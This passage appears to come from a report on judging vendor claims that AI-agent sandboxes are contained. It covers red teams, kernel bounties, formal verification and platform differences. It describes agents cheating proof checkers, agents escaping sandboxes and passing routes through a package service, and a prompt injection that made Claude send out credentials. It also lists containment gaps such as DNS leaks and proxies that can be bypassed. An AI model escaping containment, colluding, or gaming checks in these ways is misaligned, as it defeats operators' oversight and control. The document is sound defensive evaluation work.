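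The model doesn't hold when somebody attacks on purpose. Suppose an agent could try a thousand approaches against a sandbox and exactly one works. If each test run picks an approach at random, the escape rate is 0.1%, and 300 runs will all come out clean 74% of the time. But an attacker could work through the whole list, which would cost about $1,000 at a dollar per attempt, and then use the successful approach every time. That would raise the escape rate from 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change to the sandbox.

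Containment has no single escape rate that a vendor could measure once and publish. A configuration either has a usable flaw or it doesn't, and the rate depends on who is looking, what they know and whether they can share what they find. The agents that used OpenAI's package service as a message board could pass on every route they discovered, and the agents in the institute's tests passed on their accounts. More random trials would have been a poor guide to either case. A better way to test a claim that containment withstands attackers is to give skilled people and models a good chance of escaping and see whether they do.

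### How red teams work

A red team is a group of people or AI systems that attacks a product to find its weaknesses. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can study the design, follow a promising lead for days and drop an approach that isn't working, so its failed attacks are more informative than the same number of random trials. How much more informative they are depends on the terms of the exercise, which the vendor usually sets.

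The first of these terms is scope, the list of things the team may attack. A team allowed to attack only the virtual machine would not have tested the package service that OpenAI's agents escaped through. Customers can compare the scope with the trusted computing base, because anything the claim depends on that is out of scope remains untested. Vendors often leave out the parts they don't control, such as a cloud provider's identity service.

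The vendor also decides how much the team knows. Testers with the source code and the actual configuration can spend their time on attacks, whereas outsiders may spend most of it working out how the system works. Marchand and colleagues measured this effect with AI models by telling some of them which weakness was present. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little overall difference to GPT-5. A vendor that says "cannot" has no good reason to withhold this information, because its claim should hold even against attackers who have the information. Attackers can already read the code of gVisor, Firecracker and OpenShell, which are open source.

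Testing time has the same effect as a model's token budget. Two weeks is a common length for a commercial test, but the agents in the OpenAI incident first wrote to the package service in April and reached Hugging Face in July. A test report should therefore state how many working days human testers had and how many tokens models had. Common Criteria evaluators also consider the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack needs.

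The agents in SandboxEscapeBench had little more than a command line, and Marchand and colleagues expect that memory or web search might improve the agents' results. A serious red team would use the strongest models it can get, with their safeguards switched off. Anthropic now uses pre-release models to attack its own virtualisation software, which gives its engineers some time to fix the flaws they find before customers or attackers have equally capable models. Few other vendors can do this with their own models, and a company that rents models from Anthropic or OpenAI will usually test with the same ones its attackers can rent.

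The vendor normally pays for the red team's work and chooses what to publish, so a one-page letter reporting "no critical findings" may follow several rounds in which the team escaped containment and the vendor fixed the problem. A customer would learn more from those earlier findings, which show where the design was weak, how hard the team had to work, and whether each fix closed a whole class of flaw or just the route the testers used. The vendor can describe all of this by class of flaw without publishing instructions for an attack.

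### What bounties add

A bug bounty opens the test to anyone and pays only for success. Google has run some of the most useful ones for containment. In 2021, it tripled its rewards for Linux kernel exploits, to $31,337 for a flaw that already had a patch and up to $50,337 for an unpatched flaw or a new technique (Google, 2021). Researchers had to break into a real installation of Google's Kubernetes service and capture a "flag", a secret that proves the attack worked.

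Researchers were allowed to attack any part of that service, including the software it depends on. Yet every flag captured by 2022 came from a container breakout through a kernel flaw, according to a Google statement in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*. These captures are better evidence about shared kernels than a count of published flaws, because each one required a working attack on a maintained system.

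The successor programme, kernelCTF, concentrates on the kernel and aims to make exploitation harder. When the main target ran Linux 6.1, Google's rules offered $21,337 for a successful exploit. Three bonuses could raise this to $71,337: $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it didn't need a kernel feature that exposes more of the kernel to attack, and $20,000 if the flaw was a zero-day. The first bonus shows that a low average escape rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker who has found a flaw will succeed, since Google expects a good exploit to work nine times out of ten.

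Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (April 2026) describes a win worth $10,500, which matches the lower of two rewards that those rules set for the kernel in Google's Kubernetes service. The security company found the flaw with an automated system built on language models. It says the system has found more than 300 bugs in the Linux kernel and earned more than $100,000 in bounties. Some of those bugs had probably been there for years, as the SCTP flaw had. Few people had the resources to examine the kernel closely in 2021, but software can now do so, and a vendor's old assumptions about how much effort an escape takes may no longer hold.

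kernelCTF also accepts flaws that already have a public patch, provided the target doesn't have it yet. These wins measure the delay between a fix and its installation, which is the same weakness that let OpenAI's agents take over a machine with a published kernel flaw. Winners have to publish their exploits before Google pays, and Google recommends that they wait 30 days after disclosure. An auditor can therefore look up which kernel versions somebody has broken and ask the vendor when it stopped using them.

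The kvmCTF programme is more relevant to microVMs. It covers KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which Google Cloud and Firecracker both use. *Virtual Escape; Real Reward*, Google's launch announcement as shared in a forum post by vtqhtr413, calls KVM a "fundamental security boundary" and invites researchers to help harden it. A vendor whose product depends on KVM can point to the programme as a sign that others are looking for flaws there. It can't claim the same scrutiny for the parts it wrote itself, such as its virtual devices, its gateway or the code that sets up each sandbox.

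An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of security, because nobody knows how many people tried. The target may be strong, the reward may be too small for the work, or somebody may have found a way out and sold it elsewhere. Counting the payouts doesn't give a success rate either. In kernelCTF, Google replaced the version of the main target every two to four weeks on average, and only the first exploit of each version earned a reward. If ten teams had been able to break the same version, only one would have been paid.

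### What a test report should disclose

A test report is useful as evidence if a reader can work out what it would have taken for the test to fail. That requires the same conditions as the claim itself, plus the effort behind the test and the method for detecting an escape. For the OpenShell statement set out earlier, an adequate summary might read like this invented one:

> In November 2026, four testers and two AI models with safeguards off tried to send a marked file from OpenShell 0.0.85 to a server outside the named policy. They had the source code and the full configuration, but no kernel zero-day and no access to the host or the operator's account. The test took 60 working days and two billion tokens. The testers found two routes out in the first week, and the vendor closed both. They then made 3,200 automated runs on the corrected version and discarded 200 because the sandbox crashed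 or the model refused. They confirmed that each of the remaining 3,000 runs included at least one real attempt, and none succeeded. The testers also planted 50 fake transfers in the logs, and the monitor caught 48.

If the attempts were independent, 3,000 attempts with no detected bypass and a monitor that catches 96% of transfers put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the bypass rate. The two early findings are better evidence about what attackers could do, because they show that the design had gaps until the week of the test. The summary also shows what nobody tested, including leaks through permitted destinations and attacks by someone with a kernel zero-day.

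The full report should include the instructions the models received, since Siren found that a few sentences can change how often a model reaches outside. It should explain whether the runs could affect each other through shared storage or public websites, and how the testers chose the tasks. It should name whoever paid for the test and state whether that party could delay or remove findings.

Finally, the report needs an expiry date. The vendor could commit to repeating the test after any change to the policy or the software, and whenever a clearly more capable model becomes available, even if its own product hasn't changed. In 2026 the second condition would have required a new test every few months.

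## What formal proof can and cannot establish

A tester can try many attacks and still miss one that an attacker finds. In formal verification, engineers describe a program or configuration mathematically and prove that it has a stated property in every situation the description allows. Such a proof comes closer than any other kind of evidence to supporting the word "cannot", but it doesn't cover anything the engineers left out of the description.

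### How a proof covers every case

Engineers start with a model, a precise mathematical description of the system and every step it can take. They state the property they want in the same language, for example that no program can change another program's memory. They also write down their assumptions about anything the model leaves out, such as the processor working as its manual describes. Then they prove that the property follows from the model and the assumptions, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

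Suppose a tiny kernel hands out pages of memory, and we want to prove that no page ever has two owners. The kernel can only give a free page to a program or take a page back. When the machine starts, nobody owns any page, so the claim is true. If it is true at some moment, it is still true after the kernel gives away a free page or takes one back. Checking the starting state and the two operations is therefore enough to prove that no sequence of requests, however long or malicious, can give a page two owners.

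A conclusion proved about a model of a kernel may be false for the real kernel if the kernel has an operation that the model lacks, or if a programmer made a mistake in the code that checks whether a memory page is free. The strongest results therefore include a proof that the code matches the model.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for mainstream operating systems. In July 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the C code does exactly what a formal specification requires. The proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, and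 the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Anderson wanted the enforcing mechanism to be small enough for complete analysis, and these figures suggest how small that is.

Functional correctness does not guarantee that the specification is a good one. If a specification let every program read every file, a flawless implementation would too. seL4's developers therefore also proved that the specification can stop an application from changing data without permission, interfering with other applications' resources or learning information it should not have. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted on the processors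 the proof covers.

The confidentiality proof compares two hypothetical runs of the machine that differ only in one application's secret data. If an application without permission to read that data sees the same thing in both runs, none of the secret has reached it. The model includes everything the kernel stores, but not how long the hardware takes, so the proof does not rule out covert timing channels. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, researchers reported progress on proving protection against these channels, but the work was unfinished.

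The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything else the proofs take for granted. On Arm processors, this includes about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works and that any devices with direct access to memory behave properly. Heiser adds that the verification applies only to a single processor core. The kernel also cannot isolate two components if the system's set-up gives them write access to each other.

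According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. The foundation benefits from this claim, but the code and proofs are public, so an outsider who found such a defect could easily disprove it. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

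The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a more serious case, a critical flaw that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel, even in some verified configurations. The flaw was in code that managed the processor's cache, which the proof had assumed was correct. The same release fixed a virtual machine escape in a configuration that had no proof. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the flaws.

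Given this record, an agent platform can run on seL4 without being covered by its proof. Coding agents usually need Linux, which would have to run in a virtual machine on seL4. The seL4 Foundation lists both multicore operation and virtualisation on 64-bit Intel-type processors as unverified. A vendor that used these configurations on an ordinary server would have a well-made kernel, but no proof for the version its customers relied on. Neutrality, a European company, is building a hosting platform on seL4 and aims to extend the proof to isolation between customers.

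### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS decided to verify only one part of its hypervisor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a small Rust program that sits beneath the main hypervisor and controls which memory each virtual machine can use. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) explains that the rest of the hypervisor must go through a narrow interface and cannot reach customers' workloads directly. In effect, AWS moved the enforcement into a reference monitor small enough to analyse.

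The proofs show that the engine's code matches its specification and that one virtual machine cannot see or affect another's private data. They also rule out memory errors and crashes in the verified code. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 in 2026.

AWS has described the coverage of its proofs in different ways. In its December announcement, it claimed functional correctness "for all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues use the same phrase, but then list what the proofs currently cover: the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some of the fault handling. The proofs do not yet cover device management or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but AWS has verified most of the core of one component.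 That is still a major achievement for software that runs in a commercial cloud, and customers can learn the limits of the verification from the same post.

Saidi also says that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. seL4's developers have removed the compiler assumption for some processors, but AWS has not. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, and InfoQ (2026) reported that customers would get access too. An outsider with access could run the proof checker and, more usefully, read the theorem statements.

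The engine protects virtual machines on AWS's Graviton5 processors from each other and from AWS's own staff. If a vendor runs 20 agents inside one virtual machine, the proof does not cover the boundaries between them, or where an agent can send data over a network connection it is allowed to use. The data leak in AWS's Bedrock sandbox went through DNS lookups, so a verified hypervisor would not have prevented it.

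### Checking cloud permissions and networks

Many containment failures start with a wrong setting, and settings are much easier to verify than a kernel. Amazon's Zelkova verifies access policies, the rules that determine who may do what with a customer's cloud storage and other services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) explains how Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that one policy allows and another forbids. If no such request exists, the first policy is no more permissive than the second.

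One example is an access policy for a folder of course files. The policy lets everyone read the folder but stops students from reading the exam answers. A tester who logged in as a student would find the answers blocked. Zelkova checks all possible requests, including those from people who are not students, and finds that any member of the public can read the answers and the class roster.

A company could use the same method to check that an agent is allowed to write only to two named storage areas. The solver resolves 99% of real policy questions in under 160 milliseconds, so the company could repeat the check after every policy edit. The result depends on Amazon's formulas matching how its services treat requests. Whether a request succeeds may also depend on both the user's policies and the resource's, so checking a single policy may not be enough.

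*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) describes Tiros, a tool that answers similar questions about networks without sending any traffic. Tiros combines a snapshot of one customer's machines, routes and firewalls with a formal description, in more than 240 rules, of how AWS networking works. On 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6. Larger networks can take much longer. One artificial network of 10,000 machines took the same solver almost an hour, though the other solver finished in 81 seconds.

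*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), a post on Amazon's technology blog All Things Distributed, is less careful about the limits. It tells customers that results from such tools can be "proven with mathematical certainty", but that certainty applies only to the logic. Whether the answer is true of the network also depends on Amazon's rules being right and the snapshot being current, and one new firewall rule can make the snapshot out of date.

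### A sandbox that only looks isolated

The choice of question matters as much as the quality of the proof. Suppose a sandbox has no direct route to the internet, but it can reach a package proxy, which fetches software for it, and the proxy can reach the internet. A model of this network needs only two facts:

- route(sandbox, proxy)
- route(proxy, internet)

An auditor uses the tool to check whether route(sandbox, internet) holds. That route is not among the listed facts, so the tool correctly reports that no direct route exists. The vendor then writes "isolated" in its security documentation.

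To ask about routes through intermediaries, the auditor adds two rules:

- reach(*x*, *y*) holds if route(*x*, *y*) holds.
- reach(*x*, *y*) holds if reach(*x*, *z*) and reach(*z*, *y*) both hold for some *z*.

Tiros uses rules of the same form to find machines that a user can reach by going through other machines. Here the first rule gives reach(sandbox, proxy) and reach(proxy, internet). The second rule combines them, with the proxy as *z*, to give reach(sandbox, internet). So the sandbox is not isolated, even though nothing in the network has changed.

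The second answer may be too pessimistic. A well-built proxy might fetch packages from approved registries and refuse all other requests, so the agent couldn't send a file to an arbitrary destination. To account for this, the auditor has to describe what the proxy does with each request.

| Question | Assumption about the proxy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a direct route from the sandbox to the internet? | None | No |
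| Is there a route through any chain of machines? | It may pass on anything | Yes |
| Is there a route for anything except package requests to approved registries? | It forwards only those requests | No, if the proxy really works this way |

The last answer is the most useful to a customer, but it holds only if the proxy has no flaws. OpenAI's package service was flawed in the incident that led agents to Hugging Face. None of the three questions would have revealed the agents' message board in that incident. To find it, an auditor would need a separate rule that information flows from *x* to *y* whenever *x* can write something that *y* can read.

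Proxies that store data are harder to model because their response to a request can depend on earlier requests. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (2016) addresses this problem for components such as caches and some firewalls.

Kubernetes users can apply similar methods, though the tools are less established than Amazon's. *Cilium and VDM* (Kulik and Boudjadar, 2024) explores how to model the network policies of Cilium, a popular Kubernetes network plugin, in a formal specification language. It focuses on industrial control systems, which need strict separation between components, and notes that many policies in use are never analysed. *Agile Network Access Control in the Container Age* (2019) draws on machine-checked models of firewalls and routing to help engineers write access rules for containers. Both papers deal with what the rules mean, not whether the cluster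 enforces them, so a cluster whose plugin ignores network policies could pass such an analysis and still let all traffic through.

### Proofs about agents and proofs by agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that a policy at an agent's boundary holds whatever the agent requests. The proof assumes the AI model could attempt any action, so it does not depend on the model's training, instructions or intentions. A more capable model therefore cannot invalidate the proof, whereas a clean test result may be out of date within months.

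However, the proof openly assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface in the model. This assumption is non-bypassability itself, the property a buyer wants to establish. A vendor could use such a proof to show that its gateway makes the right decision about each request it receives, but would need other evidence that the agent has no way around the gateway.

Other proposals leave the boundary itself to be secured separately. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) deals with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. It proposes that each skill come with a proof that it stays within its declared permissions. The marketplace's software can check that proof again whenever an agent loads the skill. The paper describes the sandbox as the next layer of defence.

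*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) uses the Z3 solver to check sandbox infrastructure, but only for certain arithmetic errors. Any error the solver finds is reachable according to the researchers' encoding of the code. The researchers chose a method that misses some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, so a clean result does not show that the code is correct. A vendor whose sandbox passed such a check could still truthfully say that it had used formal verification.

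AI agents can also write the proofs, which may make verification practical for companies that could never spend 11 person-years on it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified software without human review of the code, but it warns that agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". Its remedy is to trust no agent or solver by default. Each answer accepted from a solver must come with a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. The agents proved those checking programs correct.

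Someone still has to make sure that the agent proved the right thing. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes a system in which agents write proofs about whether real-time software will meet its deadlines. An agent might cheat by changing the statement it was supposed to prove, or by getting the checker to accept it without a real proof. ProsaBuddy's audit looks for both, but nobody has formally verified the audit. The system also runs its agents in a sandbox that limits which files they can read and change, which helps protect the proofs. A vendor that used agents to verify its own sandbox would therefore have to explain how it had contained those agents.

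Machines can do more and more of the proof-writing, but people still need to read the specification closely, which is where *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* says "human attention now belongs."

### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence of where verified software goes wrong comes from distributed systems, in which several computers keep consistent copies of the same data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

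| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server crashed because it expected every request to arrive in one piece |
| Specification | 2 | Researchers disabled the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had actually crashed |
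| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The crashed prover is the most alarming case, because the tool would have approved an obviously incorrect program. The fault was outside the verifier's core, in a small program that read its output. That program stopped at the first message and missed the one reporting the crash.

The connecting code and specifications that contained most of the bugs typically ran to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the least unverified code. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified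 systems is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

Formal verification gives code a kind of double protection. If a programmer makes a mistake in verified code, the proof will normally fail. The mistake survives only if the specification or the verifier has a flaw that happens to hide it. In unverified code, the programmer's mistake is enough on its own to introduce a vulnerability.

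The study matters for containment because brokers and gateways contain a lot of this connecting code. A vendor could verify its policy engine perfectly and still have a flaw in the code that reads the agent's message. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this kind of code, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A red team with limited time would do well to start there and test the proved part last.

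### Do proofs cover too little?

The failures described earlier give sceptics of formal proof a good case. A perfectly verified kernel would not have closed the open connection in Anthropic's hacking tests, stopped the leak from Claude Cowork or prevented most of the escapes that Pillar Security found.

Some parts of the OpenShell statement set out earlier would be much easier to prove than others. A solver could quickly check what the policy file allows, and a determined team might verify the proxy. But the statement also relies on the Linux kernel, which blocks every way out except the proxy, and Linux is thousands of times larger than seL4. A vendor that verified only the policy file and the proxy could not claim to have proved the statement.

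Formal proof can eliminate whole classes of flaw. seL4's proof rules out buffer overflows and several other common programming errors throughout the verified code. Such a proof would have ruled out the memory error that stayed in Linux for 18 years. This becomes more valuable as AI systems get better at finding flaws, because the verified code has none of these errors for them to find.

A proof makes its assumptions explicit. Anyone who doubts seL4 on Arm can concentrate on roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code and a short list of conditions about the hardware and set-up. Attackers will examine those assumptions too, and Anthropic's recent reports suggest that the assumptions get less safe as AI improves. Extending a proof shortens the list of assumptions and can reveal flaws. Several problems fixed in the July 2026 release of seL4 were found because engineers were proving a new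 configuration correct.

The sceptic is right that a proof about one component is weak evidence for a whole product. But that is a better reason to check more things than to do without proofs, and the cheapest checks address some of the most common failures. For example, a reachability check on the actual test network would probably have found Anthropic's open connection. A kernel proof costs far more, although a vendor can build on one that someone else has paid for.

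### Questions for a vendor who says "formally verified"

- *What property did you prove?* The vendor should be able to state it in a sentence and show the formal version. "We verified the sandbox" could refer to anything from full isolation to the absence of one kind of arithmetic error.
- *Which product, version and settings does the proof cover?* The buyer needs to compare them with what it will actually run, including the type of processor and the number of cores. If the proof covers only some operations, the vendor should list the others.
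- *Did you prove that every action goes through the verified component, or did you assume it?* If it was an assumption, the vendor needs separate evidence for non-bypassability.
- *Does the proof apply to the program that runs?* It may stop at a design or at the source code, in which case the buyer also has to trust the programmers or the compiler.
- *Which ways of passing on information did you include?* Ask specifically about intermediaries, shared files, permitted destinations and timing.
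- *Who tests the assumptions?* A vendor that can't produce a list of them probably has not tested them. Each item should have someone responsible for it and a recent test result.
- *Who wrote the specification, and who else has read it?* This matters most when AI wrote the proof. The reviewer should understand the product well enough to notice a missing requirement.
- *Can we run the check ourselves and watch it fail?* Ask the vendor to remove an important protection from a copy of the code and run the verification again. If the altered code still passes, either the specification does not require that protection or the verification tools are broken.
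- *What happens after an update?* The vendor should repeat the proof for every release and check the configuration after every change. Otherwise "formally verified" may describe a version that customers no longer use.

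## Whether a claim shown on one platform holds on another

A vendor tests or proves its containment on particular machines, but customers may run the product on very different ones. The same version, with the same policy file, might run on a developer's laptop, a Kubernetes cluster and a cloud provider's sandbox service. The file only specifies the rules. Each platform enforces them with different software, and some platforms don't enforce certain rules at all.

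### Inspecting the settings and testing what they do

In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator can submit a network policy that blocks all outbound traffic, and the cluster will store it even if the network plugin cannot enforce it. Such a policy "will have no effect", according to the Kubernetes documentation. According to minikube's *Network Policy*, a default installation of minikube, a tool for running Kubernetes on a laptop, does not support network policies. A developer using it could write an allowlist, see it listed in the cluster, and still be running an agent with open internet access.

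An auditor who only inspected the configuration would find that policy and might report the sandbox as isolated. ARMO's *C-0205* describes a check, from a standard security benchmark, for whether the plugin supports network policies. It is done manually by reading the plugin's documentation. That would catch a plugin that isn't documented as enforcing policies, but not one that enforces them wrongly.

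Conformance testing can catch the second kind, because the tester applies a policy and observes which connections succeed. Kubernetes (2021) describes a tool that does this with a standard set of pods. The tool exposed a bug, since fixed, in a plugin called OVN Kubernetes. Certain policies later made the plugin block legitimate traffic, even after every policy had been deleted. The bug blocked too much traffic rather than too little, but nobody would have found it by reading the policy file.

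Two plugins can both conform to the Kubernetes rules and still treat the same file differently, because the rules leave several points open:

- A policy that denies all traffic is only guaranteed to block three protocols (TCP, UDP and SCTP). A plugin may let others through, such as the one behind the "ping" command.
- Some pods share the network of the machine they run on. Most plugins ignore these pods when they apply policies.
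- When an administrator tightens a policy, some plugins may leave existing connections open.
- A pod can start unprotected if the plugin has not finished processing a new policy, and Kubernetes has no way to report when it has finished.

Standard network policies also only add permissions. If anyone adds a second policy that allows all egress from the same pods, no other standard policy can block that traffic. An auditor could find the vendor's policy file intact while the sandbox allowed all outbound traffic. *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a feature in GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, for administrators who don't want to rely only on rules that individual teams manage.

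The standard policy matches IP addresses, not names, so an allowlist of websites needs a feature that matches names. Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project for running agents, uses the Cilium plugin to add this feature in a worked example, *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*. A script in the example tries to copy a GitHub repository into two sandboxes, and the copy succeeds only in the one that has permission. The script then adds a rule for the second sandbox and confirms that the copy works there too.

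Testing both outcomes is important because a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass a test that only looked for blocked traffic. The example doesn't test every route. The blocked sandbox can still look up GitHub's address, so a tester worried about DNS leaks, like the one BeyondTrust found at AWS, would need another test. The example also won't run unchanged on GKE Autopilot, the more managed version of Google's service, which offers Google's own type of domain rule instead of Cilium's. A customer who moved there would have to rewrite the allowlist and test it again.

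### macOS, Linux and Windows

On a developer's own computer, a coding agent depends on the operating system's isolation features. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to Codex, says that the implementation differs between macOS, Linux, native Windows and WSL2 (a way to run Linux inside Windows), but that "the idea is the same". A shared idea is not enough reason to assume that test results from one implementation apply to another.

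Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands can behave very differently across machines with the same settings file. It uses macOS's built-in Seatbelt framework, and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2. Anthropic says commands run unsandboxed on native Windows. On the other systems, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can make it exit instead. Without that setting, Claude Code might enforce the allowlist on only one of two Linux laptops with identical policy files.

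Even when the sandbox is running, its protection differs by platform. On WSL2, it needs an optional filter to stop commands from starting Windows programs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate version that can wrap all of Claude Code and protects certain sensitive files in a project. On macOS, this version checks for protected files whenever a program writes a file, but on Linux it lists them only once, at launch, so it does not protect files in projects that the agent creates or downloads later. The Linux version is therefore weaker against the kind of escape that Pillar Security found, in which an agent writes a file that a trusted program later acts on.

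OpenAI had to build its own sandbox for Windows because Windows had no ready-made one that suited a coding agent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen describes a first prototype that worked without administrator rights and so could not add firewall rules. Instead, it set the proxy address that programs use to one that didn't work, so most ordinary tools failed to connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the proxy setting and open its own connection. The current design runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses a firewall rule to block that account's outbound traffic.

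Setting up the account and the rule requires administrator rights, and some companies don't allow this on their laptops. OpenAI's guide *Windows* says Codex may then fall back to a weaker mode, which limits network access in much the same way as the prototype. Stricter laptop rules may therefore leave a company with a weaker sandbox. The guide also says the native Windows sandbox keeps "the same security", which cannot be true of both modes.

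Linux security rules cause a similar problem. Ubuntu 24.04 and later have a default restriction that prevents bubblewrap from working. Anthropic's fix exempts only bubblewrap, whereas OpenAI suggests a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine. Either fix gets the sandbox running, but OpenAI's also removes a protection against every other program on the computer.

Claude Code uses proxy settings too, but a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring them. On Linux, the sandbox gives commands no other network connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks other connections. Two vendors could both say that "traffic goes through our proxy" when only one enforces it. A tester can check whether a vendor does by running a program that ignores the proxy settings and seeing whether it connects.

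### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic contains its three main agent products in three different ways, so its account of them is a useful comparison. On the claude.ai website, the agent's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's own computer is never at risk, so the containment mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and customers from each other. The drawback is that the agent can't keep its workspace between sessions or access the user's files.

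Claude Code works directly on a developer's machine. At first, it asked for approval before it changed files, ran shell commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. An operating-system sandbox reduced the requests by 84%, but the remaining ones still depend on the user being able to tell whether a command is dangerous.

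Most users of Cowork cannot judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave that product a fixed boundary. Its virtual machine has its own kernel and can access only the folders shared with it, and credentials stay on the host.

The same attack can have very different results under these designs. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Its ordinary instructions hid a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and egress hold against such an attack, because the model was doing what its user had asked. Even when Claude Code's sandbox is on, it lets commands read credential files by default. In Cowork, Claude should not be able to find the file from the same prompt unless the user has shared its folder. But that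 result would not show that Cowork protects files the user has shared, and the leak through Anthropic's own service proved that it once failed to protect them.

Cowork's boundary has also moved. Originally, the agent loop (the program that passes messages between the model and its tools) ran inside the virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable because the agent could not respond to explain the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept only code execution inside. It also moved the local connectors, which link the agent to other software, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host.

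Anthropic says that moving the loop to the host had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is reasonable for code, but the move weakened a broader claim. In the original design, no process outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, which Anthropic counted as a strength. An auditor would now need to check whether the loop on the host can grant them. Local connectors run like any other software the user installs, so the administrator has to decide which ones to allow. The claim "Everything the agent does happens inside the virtual machine" would have been much closer to the truth for the first version of Cowork than for the current one, though both versions have the same product name.

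Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained administrator rights inside the guest. The guest enforces the other four, so a vendor that tested all six against an ordinary program could not assume that all six would hold against an attacker who controlled the guest.

Stronger isolation also reduced visibility, because Cowork's virtual machine keeps out a company's security software, so the company can only read logs afterwards. A company that switched from Claude Code to Cowork would get a stronger boundary, but it would need new evidence for any part of its safety argument that relied on detecting an agent's misbehavior as it happened.

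### One allowlist on four platforms

Suppose a vendor claims that an agent cannot send data to any destination outside the allowlist, and ships the same list for four platforms. The earlier OpenShell statement specifies a single configuration, whereas this vendor applies one claim to all four platforms.

| Platform | What enforces the allowlist | Who configures it | What must be trusted | Evidence that would settle it in practice |
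|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | A local proxy, plus an operating-system sandbox or firewall that closes other routes | The developer, within any limits an administrator has locked | The host's kernel, the proxy, the sandbox software and anyone who can change its settings | Connection tests from inside the sandbox on each operating system, including with a program that ignores the proxy; a check that the agent won't start without the sandbox |
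| Managed Kubernetes cluster with ordinary containers | The network plugin, plus a gateway if the rules depend on the content of requests | The cluster's administrators and any team that can add policies | The shared kernel, the plugin, the cluster's management software and anyone who can edit policies or pod labels | The plugin's conformance results, every policy that applies to the pod, and connection tests from a pod that has just started |
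| Cluster with gVisor or microVMs | The same plugin and gateway | The same people, plus whoever selects the runtime | The same components, plus gVisor or the hypervisor that protects the host's kernel | The same tests repeated with the stronger runtime, plus evidence that it really started the pod |
| Cloud provider's sandbox service | The provider's network controls, in the mode the customer chose | The provider, and the customer for the mode, permissions and any DNS rules | The provider's hypervisor, management systems and staff | A written definition of the mode, connection and DNS tests from inside, and notice of any changes |

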